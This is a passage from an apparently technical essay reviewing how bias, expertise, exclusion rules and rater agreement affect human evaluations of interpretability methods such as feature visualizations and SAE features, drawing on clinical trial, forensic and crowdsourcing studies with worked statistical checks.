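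Nobody has shown that this happened. Blinding may also have failed in some of the trials classified as blinded, or the researchers may have misclassified some trials, and either problem would push the ratio towards 1. Adjusting for trial size, missing data or concealment one at a time barely changed the result. The usual bias may also be small. MetaBLIND's interval is compatible with an average exaggeration of up to 14%, but it is hard to reconcile with an average of 36% across ordinary trials. Trials with two sets of assessors are rare and may not be typical.

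The same-patient studies are better evidence that knowing the treatment can shift an assessor's scores, but MetaBLIND is a good reason not to assume a shift of a third in every unblinded trial.

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of within-trial and between-trial comparisons, and its results support a real but modest average bias. For yes-or-no outcomes, comparisons within 83 trials gave a ratio of 0.86 for unblinded assessors (interval 0.81 to 0.92), a figure in which Pitre and colleagues had moderate confidence. Comparisons between trials gave 0.82 before adjustment (low confidence) and 1.04 after it (very low confidence). The adjusted ratio rests on one study, which has the same number of meta-analyses and trials as MetaBLIND.

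### Tumours on scans

In cancer trials, doctors and patients often know which drug the patient is taking, so some trials have central reviewers assess the tumours in addition to the local doctors. Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared the two sets of assessments in *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*.

Local doctors slightly exaggerated the benefit when the outcome was the time until a patient's cancer grew or the patient died. The ratio of hazard ratios was 0.95 across 92 reports, with an interval from 0.91 to 0.98. There was no sign of exaggeration in the proportion of patients whose tumours shrank enough to count as a response, where the ratio was 1.00 across 74 reports.

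These figures may be small because the assessors measure tumours on scans and apply written criteria for growth and shrinkage, which leaves less room for their hopes to affect the results. Differences between trials can't explain the small figures, because both assessments came from the same trials. But the figures would understate the bias if research teams tended to omit one result when the two disagreed. Only 62% of the reports that used both kinds of assessor for tumour growth gave both results, and only 54% did so for response. In 42 of the 114 reports, it was unclear whether the central reviewers were blinded.

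### One video, two stories

Even trials that score the same patients twice usually compare scores from two different people. Frank Tuyttens and colleagues avoided this problem in *Observer bias in animal behaviour research* (2014) by having the same veterinary students score the same recordings twice. The students thought they were watching different animals.

The researchers changed only the description that came with each video. Students scored the same pigs as friendlier when told the animals were bred for good social behaviour rather than ordinary, the same cattle as panting more when told the weather was hotter rather than cooler, and the same hens as being in a better mood when told the farm was organic rather than conventional.

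The students had nothing to gain from these results, so a scorer can be biased without a personal stake, just by believing the story. Scoring a hen's mood is also quite similar to rating how meaningful a feature seems. Panting is more concrete, but the story affected those scores too.

In *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, Luke Holman and colleagues (2015) examined whether such bias affects published results. They searched the biological literature for signs of blinding and found that it was uncommon. When they matched blind and non-blind papers on similar questions in evolutionary biology, the non-blind papers tended to report larger effects and smaller p-values.

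This comparison has the same weakness as MetaBLIND, because a laboratory that works blind is probably careful in other ways. Some biologists may also work blind without reporting it. Holman's results are consistent with observer bias inflating published effects, but the video experiment is much stronger evidence that a scorer's beliefs cause the shift.

### Does expertise protect?

Professional training doesn't remove the bias, since many of the unblinded assessors in the medical trials were neurologists, surgeons and other specialists. Experts might still be harder to fool than students. The best-known direct test of experts involved fingerprint examiners.

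In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints each. Each examiner had declared the same pair a match in real casework about five years earlier, but didn't know they had seen it before. A colleague told them the prints were the pair the FBI had wrongly matched when it linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Only one examiner still called the prints a match. Three said they did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

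Four of Dror's five examiners changed their decisions, but with so few people the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 28% to over 99%. The experiment also had no control group of examiners who judged their old cases again without any story. For a baseline, Bradford Ulery and colleagues retested 72 examiners after about seven months in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), and the examiners repeated 89% of their identifications. If each of Dror's five had an 11% chance of changing their mind anyway, the chance of four or more doing so would be less than one in a thousand. The prints and the time intervals were different, so this is only a rough check, but the story very probably mattered.

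The story was also extremely strong, since it all but gave the examiners the answer. Dror and Charlton (2006) used more ordinary case information in *Why Experts Make Errors*. Six examiners each judged eight pairs from their own past cases. Half of the pairs came with information such as a suspect's confession, and the rest came with none. The examiners changed 4 of 24 decisions with the extra information and 2 of 24 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that experts are inconsistent than that context sways them.

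Larger studies by other researchers were less alarming. Hall and Player (2008) gave 70 examiners a poor-quality fingerprint, telling some that it came from a murder and others that it came from a forgery. The type of crime had no significant effect on their final decisions, although some examiners felt that it had influenced their analysis. However, the type of crime doesn't suggest whether two prints match, so this was a weak test of expectation.

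Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) told some fingerprint examiners what a famous colleague had supposedly concluded. Those examiners were more cautious, reaching fewer definite conclusions and making fewer errors than examiners who were told nothing. Laypeople who took a similar test were more easily led to wrong answers.

Expertise therefore seems to give some protection against bias, at least when the expert knows how to decline to answer. It may give less in interpretability. Fingerprint examiners can train on pairs already known to come from the same finger or from different ones, but clarity ratings have no known answers, so even a person who has rated thousands of features has never had a rating corrected.

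### From patients to features

Rating a feature's clarity is more like judging wrinkles than measuring a tumour, and medical evidence suggests that knowing the condition biases subjective scores more. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a ratio of 0.55 for clearly subjective yes-or-no outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. On rating scales, the gaps were −0.29 and −0.04. Neither analysis found a statistically significant link with subjectivity, and MetaBLIND found no such pattern, but the small bias in cancer trials is consistent with one.

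The evidence about invested scorers is more indirect. Hróbjartsson's team graded how involved the unblinded assessors were in each trial and found no significant link with the size of the bias. With only 21 trials in one analysis and 16 in the other, they could easily have missed one. They argue that assessors with strong hopes must be more biased than the average, because the average includes neutral assessors. This is plausible, though some invested assessors may overcorrect to be fair. An author who rates features while knowing which ones come from their own SAE is in much the same position as the doctor who inspects the wrinkles they have just treated. Some SAE studies hide the features' origins from raters, which should help if the raters can't guess them.

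Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average estimate of the bias to correct results even in another medical trial, because the bias varies so much in size and direction. Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, likewise say that no analysis can reliably remove such bias once it is in the data.

The raters who compared EnergyDPS with MACO saw no method names, so the bias in EnergyDPS's lead might be close to zero. If they recognized the team's images and wanted them to win, the bias might be much larger than the medical average of 0.23 standard deviations. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract that average from the lead.

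Interpretability researchers could measure the shift more cleanly than doctors can, because an image of a feature is identical each time it is viewed. A patient may recover between two examinations, and a photograph of a wrinkle isn't the same as a face. Researchers could randomly show or hide the method names and have comparable raters score the same images.

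## Do people need expertise to predict what a unit responds to?

Prediction tasks have correct answers, unlike clarity ratings, so they can show whether experts do better than lay people. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers in Tübingen, Germany, published three studies that used such tasks on image models. In the first, experts and lay people did about equally well. But that comparison involved only 23 people, and they mostly had to see what a set of pictures had in common, which doesn't require training in machine learning.

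### A single trial

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, an older image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activated one unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to choose the one that activated the unit strongly. For example, if the strong images mostly show dogs and the weak ones mostly show people, a photograph of a terrier is more likely to be the right choice than one of a cyclist.

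Participants chose a photograph by clicking a number from 1 to 3 below it to show how confident they were. They had no time limit, and after they answered, a green frame marked the correct photograph.

The reference images were either real photographs or feature visualizations made with a popular method by Chris Olah and colleagues. Some trials had no reference images. Participants scored close to 50% on these, which is what guessing would produce, so the two new photographs alone weren't enough to identify the answer.

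All ten participants in the first experiment were experts. They chose correctly in 92% of trials with real photographs as references and in 82% of trials with feature visualizations. When they chose correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. This surprised the team, who had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. The images to choose between were also photographs, which could be seen as giving the reference photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, so a good explanation should help with those.

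### Experts and lay people

The second experiment had 13 lay participants and 10 experts, who knew about or had worked with convolutional neural networks, the family of image models that includes InceptionV1. Most of the experts also knew about feature visualization. The team expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference between the groups (p = .44) and no sign that expertise helped more with one kind of reference image than the other (p = .53). Both groups did much better with photographs.

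The team also split the experts by how much they knew. With feature visualizations, the more expert participants were less accurate in the first experiment but more accurate in the second. Some of these subgroups contained only one person, so neither trend is very reliable. Computational neuroscientists, who often use similar images to study the brains of monkeys and rodents, did about as well as machine-learning researchers.

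With the full display of eighteen reference images, accuracy with feature visualizations was 82% in the experts-only experiment and 72% in the mixed one. The two experiments used different sets of units, and a difference in difficulty seems a more likely explanation than expertise. If the experts in the mixed experiment had also scored 82%, the lay participants would have had to average about 64% to bring the overall figure down to 72%, and the team would probably have found that 18-point gap in its analysis.

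### What the experimenter could still influence

The participants did not know the aim of the study. The researchers varied which kind of reference image came first, so that practice and tiredness affected both kinds about equally. They showed the lay participants the same images as the experts. The researchers' hopes could not change which photograph activated the unit more.

The experimenter could have affected how well participants understood the task and how hard they tried. The paper's first author explained the task to every participant in person and used simpler words for the lay group, describing the strongly activating images as the "favorite images" of a "computer program". If the lay participants got a clearer or more patient explanation, this may have hidden a real advantage for experts. An experimenter who expects lay people to struggle may also unintentionally discourage them,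 which would make any expert advantage look larger than it is. The experts earned €15 an hour and the lay participants €10, so the groups may also have differed in motivation.

The feedback after each trial probably mattered more. Lay participants in particular said it helped them learn new strategies. They saw the correct answer dozens of times, so the result applies to lay people who get some training during the task. Experts might have a larger advantage in the first few trials.

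Expectancy is unlikely to explain the two main results, because neither was what the team expected. Experts did no better than lay people, and photographs beat feature visualizations.

### How large a gap could 23 people reveal?

A p-value of .44 means chance would often produce a gap as large as the one between these two groups. It doesn't show that the groups were equal, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. The error bars that Borowski and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of how large a difference had to be for their experiment to detect it. The calculation below is not in their paper.

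With feature visualizations and all eighteen reference images, average accuracy was 72%, plus or minus 4 points. These error bars extend two standard errors each way, so one standard error is 2 points. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, which means that individual scores had a standard deviation of about

2 × √23 ≈ 9.6 points

The standard error of the difference between a group of 10 and a group of 13 is then

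9.6 × √(1/10 + 1/13) ≈ 4.0 points

An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true difference is at least about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 11 points. If experts were truly 5 points better in this condition, it would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time.

This estimate is too pessimistic for the test that gave p = .44, because that test averaged over eight conditions (two kinds of reference image in four different displays). Each participant completed only 20 main trials per condition. If someone's true accuracy is 72%, their score on 20 trials will vary with a standard deviation of about 10 points through luck alone:

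√(0.72 × 0.28 / 20) ≈ 0.10

Luck could therefore explain nearly all of the 9.6-point spread between participants. Over all 160 trials, luck would contribute only about 3.4 points to the spread. The smallest gap the experiment could reliably detect is then about 4 points if people hardly differ in their true accuracy, or about 6 points if their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points.

So the experiment could easily have missed a 2- or 3-point advantage for experts, but it would probably have detected a 10-point advantage. Two of the same researchers later treated a 10-point difference in this task as large enough to matter in practice. By that standard, experts and lay people probably performed equivalently. A proper test of equivalence would require setting such a margin in advance and checking whether the whole confidence interval for the gap falls inside it.

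### Prediction without intuition

Critics had wondered whether published feature visualizations look convincing only because researchers choose the best ones. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment were hand-picked, most from units that Olah and colleagues had identified as particularly interpretable. Participants did slightly better on these than on random units. The difference wasn't significant for photographs (p = .59) or feature visualizations (p = .18) alone, but it was for the two combined (p = .035). With only ten participants and nine hand-picked units, this test is also weak, though it would probably have detected a very large effect.

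The team also asked participants to rate how intuitive they found the feature visualizations for three units, on a scale from −100 to 100. The team had hand-picked these units, which should have raised the ratings, but the average was roughly neutral and participants differed greatly. In the second experiment, participants repeated the ratings at the end, and the average rose significantly for only one of the three units.

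People who could predict activations from feature visualizations therefore disagreed about whether the images made sense. If a research team had collected only intuitiveness ratings, from only three or four people, its conclusion would have depended heavily on who those people were.

Four participants said that their first gut feeling was more reliable than further thought. Borowski and colleagues were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image". If they had rated those units, they would presumably have called them hard to interpret, even though participants could predict what the units responded to. A low rating may mean only that the rater can't put the pattern into words.

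### From the laboratory to crowdworkers

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) first checked whether the laboratory result would replicate online. They calculated that they needed 260 crowdworkers for an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Each worker saw only one kind of reference image.

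| Participants | Photographs | Feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 experts in the laboratory | 92% | 82% |
| 10 experts and 13 lay people in the laboratory | 91% | 72% |
| 260 crowdworkers online | 84% | 65% |

Participants again did better with photographs, this time by 19 points, so the advantage of photographs doesn't depend on expert participants. The crowdworkers scored lower overall, and lack of expertise could be part of the reason. But each of them did only nine main trials, they took less than four minutes on average, and they saw only some of the original units, so the table can't separate the effect of expertise from the effects of practice, effort and difficulty.

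The team then used a harder task to test whether people understood what in an image activated the unit. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and chose the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, covering the head should reduce its activation more than covering the grass.

In total, 323 crowdworkers took part. They got 60% right without any reference images and about 67% with feature visualizations. Ordinary photographs, partly blurred photographs and a mixture of photographs and visualizations all helped about as much. A person could get about 63% right without reference images by always choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible.

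Two "experts" did the same task and scored between 1 and 6 points higher than the crowdworkers. They were the paper's two first authors, who had designed the task and had already labeled the main object in each test photograph. They completed all the conditions one after another, so they saw the same photographs repeatedly, while a crowdworker saw them once. Their scores reflect familiarity, motivation and practice as well as expertise in neural networks, so we can't tell from them how much the expertise helps.

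Zimmermann and colleagues use these scores as an upper limit on what people can achieve, which is more reasonable. If two people with all these advantages gained at most 6 points, lack of expertise probably isn't what kept the crowdworkers below 70%. As authors, they knew the hypotheses, but this matters less than it would in a rating study. A preference for one kind of image could make them concentrate harder on it, but it couldn't change which answers were correct.

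### Slightly harder photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the original task with two different photographs again, this time to test 767 units in nine image models. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 answers. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every model. Units in the newer and larger models were no easier to predict than those in GoogLeNet.

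These scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which one photograph was among the most activating in a very large collection and the other was among the least. For two of the models, the team repeated the task with less extreme photographs, first from around the 99th percentile of activation and the corresponding point at the low end. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were feature visualizations. With photographs as references, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people found easy in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

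Borowski and colleagues compared experts and lay people using only extreme photographs. Their participants averaged 91% with a full set of reference photographs, which left experts little room to do better. Expertise may matter more when the choice is harder and people need a precise idea of what the unit responds to, but none of the three Tübingen studies tested this.

People's confident answers were correct more often than their unconfident ones for almost all the models when the references were photographs, but for two models at most when they were feature visualizations. Colin and colleagues later found a similar mismatch between confidence and correctness with their clicking task. People's feeling that they understand a feature visualization is therefore weak evidence that they can use it.

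*Beyond Top Activations* points out that the 2023 study did not use text descriptions of units. The study shows how well people can use eighteen images to predict what a unit responds to. A person who reads only the word "blinds" might do much worse, or occasionally better if the word names something they would have overlooked in the images.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran a pilot on themselves and other members of their laboratory to decide how many units they needed. They chose insiders because they could be sure they understood the task. The pilot showed an average gap of 10 points between GoogLeNet and another model, but the main study found no practically relevant differences between any of the nine models. The pilot gap may have been due to chance, or insiders may notice differences that crowdworkers don't. The second possibility would be a reason for caution about any result based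 on laboratory members alone.

### Catch trials and exclusions

Prediction studies usually include catch trials, which have an obvious answer, to check whether people are paying attention. In the laboratory experiments, one of the two photographs in a catch trial was an exact copy of a reference image. Participants in the second experiment missed only 13 of 736 of these trials, and Borowski and colleagues excluded nobody.

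Online studies need stricter rules. In the covered-photograph task, Zimmermann and colleagues excluded crowdworkers who

- needed more than five attempts to complete a perfect practice round,
- missed more than one of three catch trials,
- chose the same side every time,
- spent less than 20 seconds on the instructions, or
- took less than 90 seconds or more than 15 minutes overall.

People without reference images had looser time limits and didn't have to repeat the practice. The team set all these rules before collecting the data, so they couldn't adjust them to get a preferred result.

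No single check is very strict. Someone guessing at random would pass the catch trials half the time and would have about a 28% chance of getting all four practice trials right within five attempts. Only about 14% of guessers would pass both, so the combination works fairly well.

The 2023 study had similar rules and rejected 57,310 of 133,310 trials, or 43%. Nearly a fifth of those were rejected only because the person had taken part more than once, which a technical problem had allowed. *SketchXplain* (2026), a study of sketches that explain image classifiers, rejected an even larger share of its participants. It recruited 466 people with strong records on the platform, and only 176 passed.

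Because of these exclusions, the accuracy figures come from a selected group of lay people. The crowdworkers in the 2023 study lived in English-speaking countries, had at least 2,000 approved tasks and understood the instructions quickly. They didn't need to know anything about neural networks, but a random sample of the public would probably do worse.

Some exclusion rules can also make features look more interpretable than they are. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people looked at example images for two SAE features, one for bare tree branches and one for bodies of water. They named the concept behind each feature and then predicted how strongly other images would activate each feature. After collecting the responses, the researchers removed people whose explanations of both features were missing or very unspecific. These people may have been careless, but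 they may also have tried and failed to see what the images had in common, in which case removing them hides failures that the study should count.

### Developers who test their own method

MACO, one of the older methods in the rating study by Zhou and colleagues, was the new method in an earlier prediction study by its own developers. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. MACO fixes the strengths at their average in natural photographs and adjusts only the positions until the unit responds strongly. This prevents the fine-grained noise that earlier methods produce in large networks.

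MACO's developers first used automatic measures, and images that resembled natural photographs scored better on some of them. They acknowledge that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation, so they also ran a version of the covered-photograph task. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Two groups saw MACO images, one with a mask that hid unimportant areas and one without. A third saw images made with the method of Olah and colleagues, and the fourth saw no reference images. Everyone completed 57 trials across three networks.

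The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high with masked MACO images as with the older images, and 1.9 times as high with unmasked ones. Someone who would get 70% right with the older images would get about 78% right with masked MACO images and 82% with unmasked ones. The older images did not help significantly compared with no images.

This is better evidence for a method than a clarity rating from its developers. Participants who saw MACO images read the same instructions as those who saw the older ones. Nobody saw both, so participants had no way to tell which method was new. The comparison with the fourth group is slightly weaker, because its members knew that other people would get examples. The instructions told them not to worry about this, but they may still have tried less hard.

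The developers influenced the difficulty of the task. In a pilot with 42 people, participants without reference images got 83% right, because the square in one of the copies often covered only background. The team then moved that square onto a different object or a different part of the same object. This was reasonable, since a visualization can add little to a task this easy. The new rule leaves more to human judgement than the original rule, in which the network's activation determined the position. But the change applied to all four groups and gave MACO no obvious advantage.

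Fel and colleagues' exclusion rule is more worrying. They dropped 17 of 191 participants for scoring significantly below chance, which with 57 trials means 21 or fewer correct answers. Only about 3% of people guessing at random would score that low, so most of the 17 were probably making a consistent mistake, such as choosing the copy that the network favoured less.

Either a confusing question or a misleading visualization could cause such a mistake. If the visualization caused it, the rule would remove the participants whom the visualization had misled most. How much this matters depends on how many of the 17 came from each group. A rule based on catch trials is safer because it doesn't use people's scores on the main trials.

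All the units in this study came from the networks' output layers and stood for familiar categories such as peacocks and broccoli. MACO may help less with units deeper inside a network, which are often hard to name.

Prediction tasks can also show developers that their methods help users less than they hoped. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes several new heatmap methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's decision. Fel was surprised when tests with users showed that heatmaps did little to help people understand networks in complex situations, although they could reveal biases in simpler ones. Developers who only ask people whether a heatmap looks sensible might never discover this.

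### Newer tests

More recent studies mix the two approaches. *VITAL* (2025), which introduces another feature visualization method, asked 58 volunteers how well each image reflected a given word. It then ran a second evaluation with a protocol from earlier research, and reports that VITAL beat existing methods. The second evaluation is useful because its protocol wasn't designed around VITAL.

*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) ran the same matching test on trained and untrained networks. For each unit, the researchers collected the 48 images with the highest activation and the 48 with the lowest, and divided each set into two clusters of 24. Participants saw one cluster as a target and chose which of two others matched it. Scores above 50% show only that the images in a cluster look alike, and even a random unit can respond to a colour or texture that people notice. The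 untrained network's scores show how much of that similarity exists before training.

Crowdsourced studies like these are unlikely to settle how much expertise helps. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) argues that the field has so few experts worldwide that the chance of recruiting one on a crowdsourcing platform is negligible. This helps researchers who want lay participants. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students without specialist knowledge rated features so that the scores would not depend only on the authors. But researchers who want to compare experts with lay people have to recruit the experts separately.

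If individual scores over 160 trials have a standard deviation of 5 or 6 points, a study would need only about 20 experts and 20 lay people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Less extreme photographs would make the test more informative, and an equal number of trials without feedback would show whether lay people start at the experts' level or only catch up with practice.

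## Do experts and non-experts give different ratings?

Experts and non-experts were about equally good at predicting what a unit responds to. They might still give different ratings, since a rating has no correct answer. An expert may see a pattern that a non-expert misses, or judge the same pattern more strictly. Either would change the score, and we couldn't tell which had happened from the score alone.

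In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) compared experts and non-experts directly. They built a system that answers questions about the parts of a neural network. For each part, it stores a structured record, called a Manifestation Unit, that lists the concepts linked to that part, the other parts that tend to be active with it, and statistics. When a user asks what "dimension 63" does, a language model looks up the record and writes an answer. They tried the system on a model that generates faces and on a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten categories, such as dog and truck.

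Nine people rated the answers about each network from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including comprehensibility, correctness and trustworthiness. Two language models also rated them.

| Raters | Face model | Picture classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 4.17 | 4.40 |
| Intermediate | 4.11 | 4.00 |
| Experts | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| All people | 4.01 | 4.05 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.25 | 4.27 |
| Claude-Opus | 4.60 | 4.52 |

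Experts gave lower average scores than beginners on every quality for both networks. Chouman and colleagues see this as appropriate scepticism from people who know more, but a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. Correctness can be partly checked because the answers quote stored statistics. In separate automatic tests, the quoted figures matched the records more than 94% of the time. Beginners rated correctness at 4.29 and 4.45 for the two networks, and experts at 3.63 and 3.72. The experts may have objected to claims other than the quoted figures, but the automatic tests are not evidence that the beginners were too generous.

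Claude-Opus gave the answers higher scores than the human average on all seven qualities. GPT-5.1's scores were higher overall, mainly because it gave very high marks for comprehensibility and coherence, but they were slightly below the human average on faithfulness, correctness and trustworthiness. Chouman and colleagues call the higher scores an "optimism bias", taking the human average as correct. But that average depends on who the raters are, since GPT-5.1's 4.27 for the classifier was well above the experts' score but below the beginners'.

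These raters scored only one system, so their leniency doesn't cancel out as it could in a comparison between systems. The paper's main text reports scores above 4 out of 5, but they would have been about 3.75 if the team had recruited only experts of this kind.

### An agreement of 0.06

An average of 4 would mean more if the raters had agreed on which answers were good. Chouman and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

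ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + leftover variance)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) would be 1 if every rater gave the good answers a 5 and the poor ones a 3. It averaged 0.066 for the face model and 0.060 for the classifier, so at least 93% of the variation in single ratings came from something other than the answers. Averaging over nine raters raises the reliability to 0.38 and 0.35, still below the 0.40 threshold under which the paper counts reliability as poor. Reaching 0.8 would take about 60 raters like these.

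The team also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the raters' disagreement with what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance agreement, the level expected if all the scores were shuffled randomly among the answers. Alpha averaged 0.021 for the face model and −0.009 for the classifier.

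Careful raters can also have agreement values this low if the answers are all about equally good, because there are then few real differences to agree on. This is plausible here, since one system wrote all the answers from similar records. In that case, the ratings could still support a claim about average quality, but they couldn't show which answers were better.

Chouman and colleagues argue instead that experts use the scale more strictly than beginners, which lowers the reliability statistics, and that the raters agree well in practice. Their main evidence is that two raters' scores for the same answer were within one point of each other 78.4% of the time for the face model and 75.9% for the classifier.

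These percentages are close to what random ratings would produce. Suppose two raters ignore the answer and each pick 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability. Of the nine equally likely pairs of scores, three match exactly (33%) and seven are within one point (78%).

| | Exact agreement | Within one point | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face model | 32.1% | 78.4% | 4.01 |
| Picture classifier | 32.1% | 75.9% | 4.05 |
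| Random choice of 3, 4 or 5 | 33.3% | 77.8% | 4.00 |

When most scores lie between 3 and 5, even raters who score at random will often agree within one point, so that agreement can't show whether the raters were careful or guessing.

The team also cites agreement among raters about which of the seven qualities were strongest. They measured it with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everybody produces the same ranking. W was 0.260 for the face model and 0.083 for the classifier. Nine people who ranked seven qualities at random would get an average W of one ninth, or 0.11, so the classifier result is no better than chance, while the face-model result is somewhat better. The team also writes that all groups rated usefulness and trustworthiness lowest, but the beginners who rated the classifier put trustworthiness third.

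### Could strict experts explain the disagreement?

If experts and beginners differed only in how they used the scale, removing the gap between the groups should raise reliability to an acceptable level. The paper does not include this check, but the published figures allow a rough one.

For the face model, 46.3% of pairs of scores were one point apart and 21.6% were at least two points apart. The variance due to disagreement is half the average squared difference, so it was at least

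(0.463 × 1² + 0.216 × 2²) / 2 ≈ 0.66

With three raters in each group, the differences between the groups' averages account for only about 0.05 of this. For the classifier, they account for about 0.09 out of at least 0.70. Removing these differences would raise the ICC to about 0.07 for both networks. Nearly all the disagreement must therefore have other sources, including disagreement among raters with the same level of expertise.

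The gap itself is also uncertain because so few people produced it. The published averages fit three people per group. Suppose that expertise makes no difference and that people's personal leniency has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The difference between two groups of three would then have a standard error of

0.4 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.33

and chance alone would often produce gaps of up to about 0.64. The observed gaps were 0.41 and 0.65. If the standard deviation were only 0.2, chance would rarely produce a gap above 0.32, and both results would look real. The four people who rated EnergyDPS and its rivals had overall averages that differed by about 0.2 on a four-point scale, so the smaller figure is quite possible. But an estimate from four people is also very rough.

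The second network provides some extra evidence but isn't a fully independent replication. The paper reports 15 raters in total and nine per network, so at least three must have rated both. Collecting more scores from the same nine people wouldn't show whether other experts are equally strict.

It seems plausible that experts are stricter, but this study can't separate the effect of expertise from the personalities of a few individuals. It provides much stronger evidence that raters can disagree almost completely about individual explanations even when their average rating looks reassuring.

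### Crowdworkers who were researchers

Studies don't always make clear who counts as an expert. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports in its main text that "human crowdworkers" rated SAE features as much more interpretable than neurons. Its appendix says they came from the Slack channel of ARENA, an AI safety training programme, whose members it describes as machine learning researchers interested in AI alignment and safety.

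The "crowdworkers" were members of this channel, who probably understood the display much better than the paid strangers from an online marketplace that many readers would imagine. The display showed the words that activated a feature most strongly, the words whose predicted probabilities changed most when the researchers switched the feature off, and passages with blue shading where the feature was active. Many members had probably also heard that SAE features were supposed to be easier to interpret than neurons.

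A general preference for SAE features can't explain all of the ratings, though. The researchers also had people rate the 30 neurons and 30 features with the largest estimated effects on each of two tasks, one about grammar and one about classifying biographies.

| Selection | Neurons (0–100) | SAE features (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effects, grammar task | 30.2 | 62.3 |
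| Largest effects, biography task | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Selected SAE features scored up to 29 points higher than random ones, while selection had almost no effect on the ratings of neurons. Raters must have responded to something in the examples, because giving every SAE feature the same bonus would not have separated selected features from random ones. Such a bonus could still account for part of the 20-point gap between random features and random neurons.

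According to the appendix, the choice of annotators "certainly influenced" the results, and ratings from a random sample of people would probably have varied more. The appendix does not say whether their average would have been higher or lower. Laypeople might have missed patterns and given lower scores, or accepted vague patterns that a researcher would reject and given higher ones.

The annotators also tended to describe features by topic, such as "text about politics", and to overlook grammar, such as a feature firing on plural nouns. Their training in machine learning didn't prevent this mistake, although a linguist might have noticed the plurals immediately.

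Another experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* tested human judgement of features by its effect on a classifier. The researchers trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse was female. A person then inspected the features the classifier relied on and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. The classifier's accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The person's judgements must have been right often enough to be useful, which we couldn't conclude from interpretability ratings alone.

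### Training people to agree

Researchers can also train raters. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for the informativeness and clarity of written explanations, such as why one sentence follows from another or why a post is implicitly hateful.

The team first recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These workers lived in the United States and had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. Their alpha was only 0.139, so the team replaced them with graduate students, whose alpha was 0.721.

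The students first saw examples of low, moderate and high quality. They then judged the informativeness and clarity of five explanations and had to get at least nine of the ten judgements right. Two of the eight candidates failed, and one of them failed again after more training. The seven who passed spent about two minutes on each explanation and earned about $15 an hour.

The improvement is very large, but training may not have caused all of it. The students also differed from the workers in their education, pay and relationship with the researchers, and the team excluded the candidate who kept failing. To isolate the effect of training, a team would have to recruit everyone from the same pool and randomly choose whom to train.

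High agreement after this kind of training partly reflects the standard students had to learn to pass the test. The "right" answers came from experienced Mechanical Turk workers, and three experts checked them. A shared standard is useful if it is good, because scores are hard to interpret when each rater defines "clarity" differently. But if the team's examples of high quality all happen to be long and fluent, the trained raters will agree that long and fluent explanations are better.

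For SAE features, a team could avoid part of this problem by choosing training examples whose meaning it knows independently. For instance, it could construct an artificial feature that fires on every plural noun and check whether candidates notice the grammatical pattern. If the team chose examples only because it found them clear, candidates would learn the team's taste.

### When one "yes" is probably wrong

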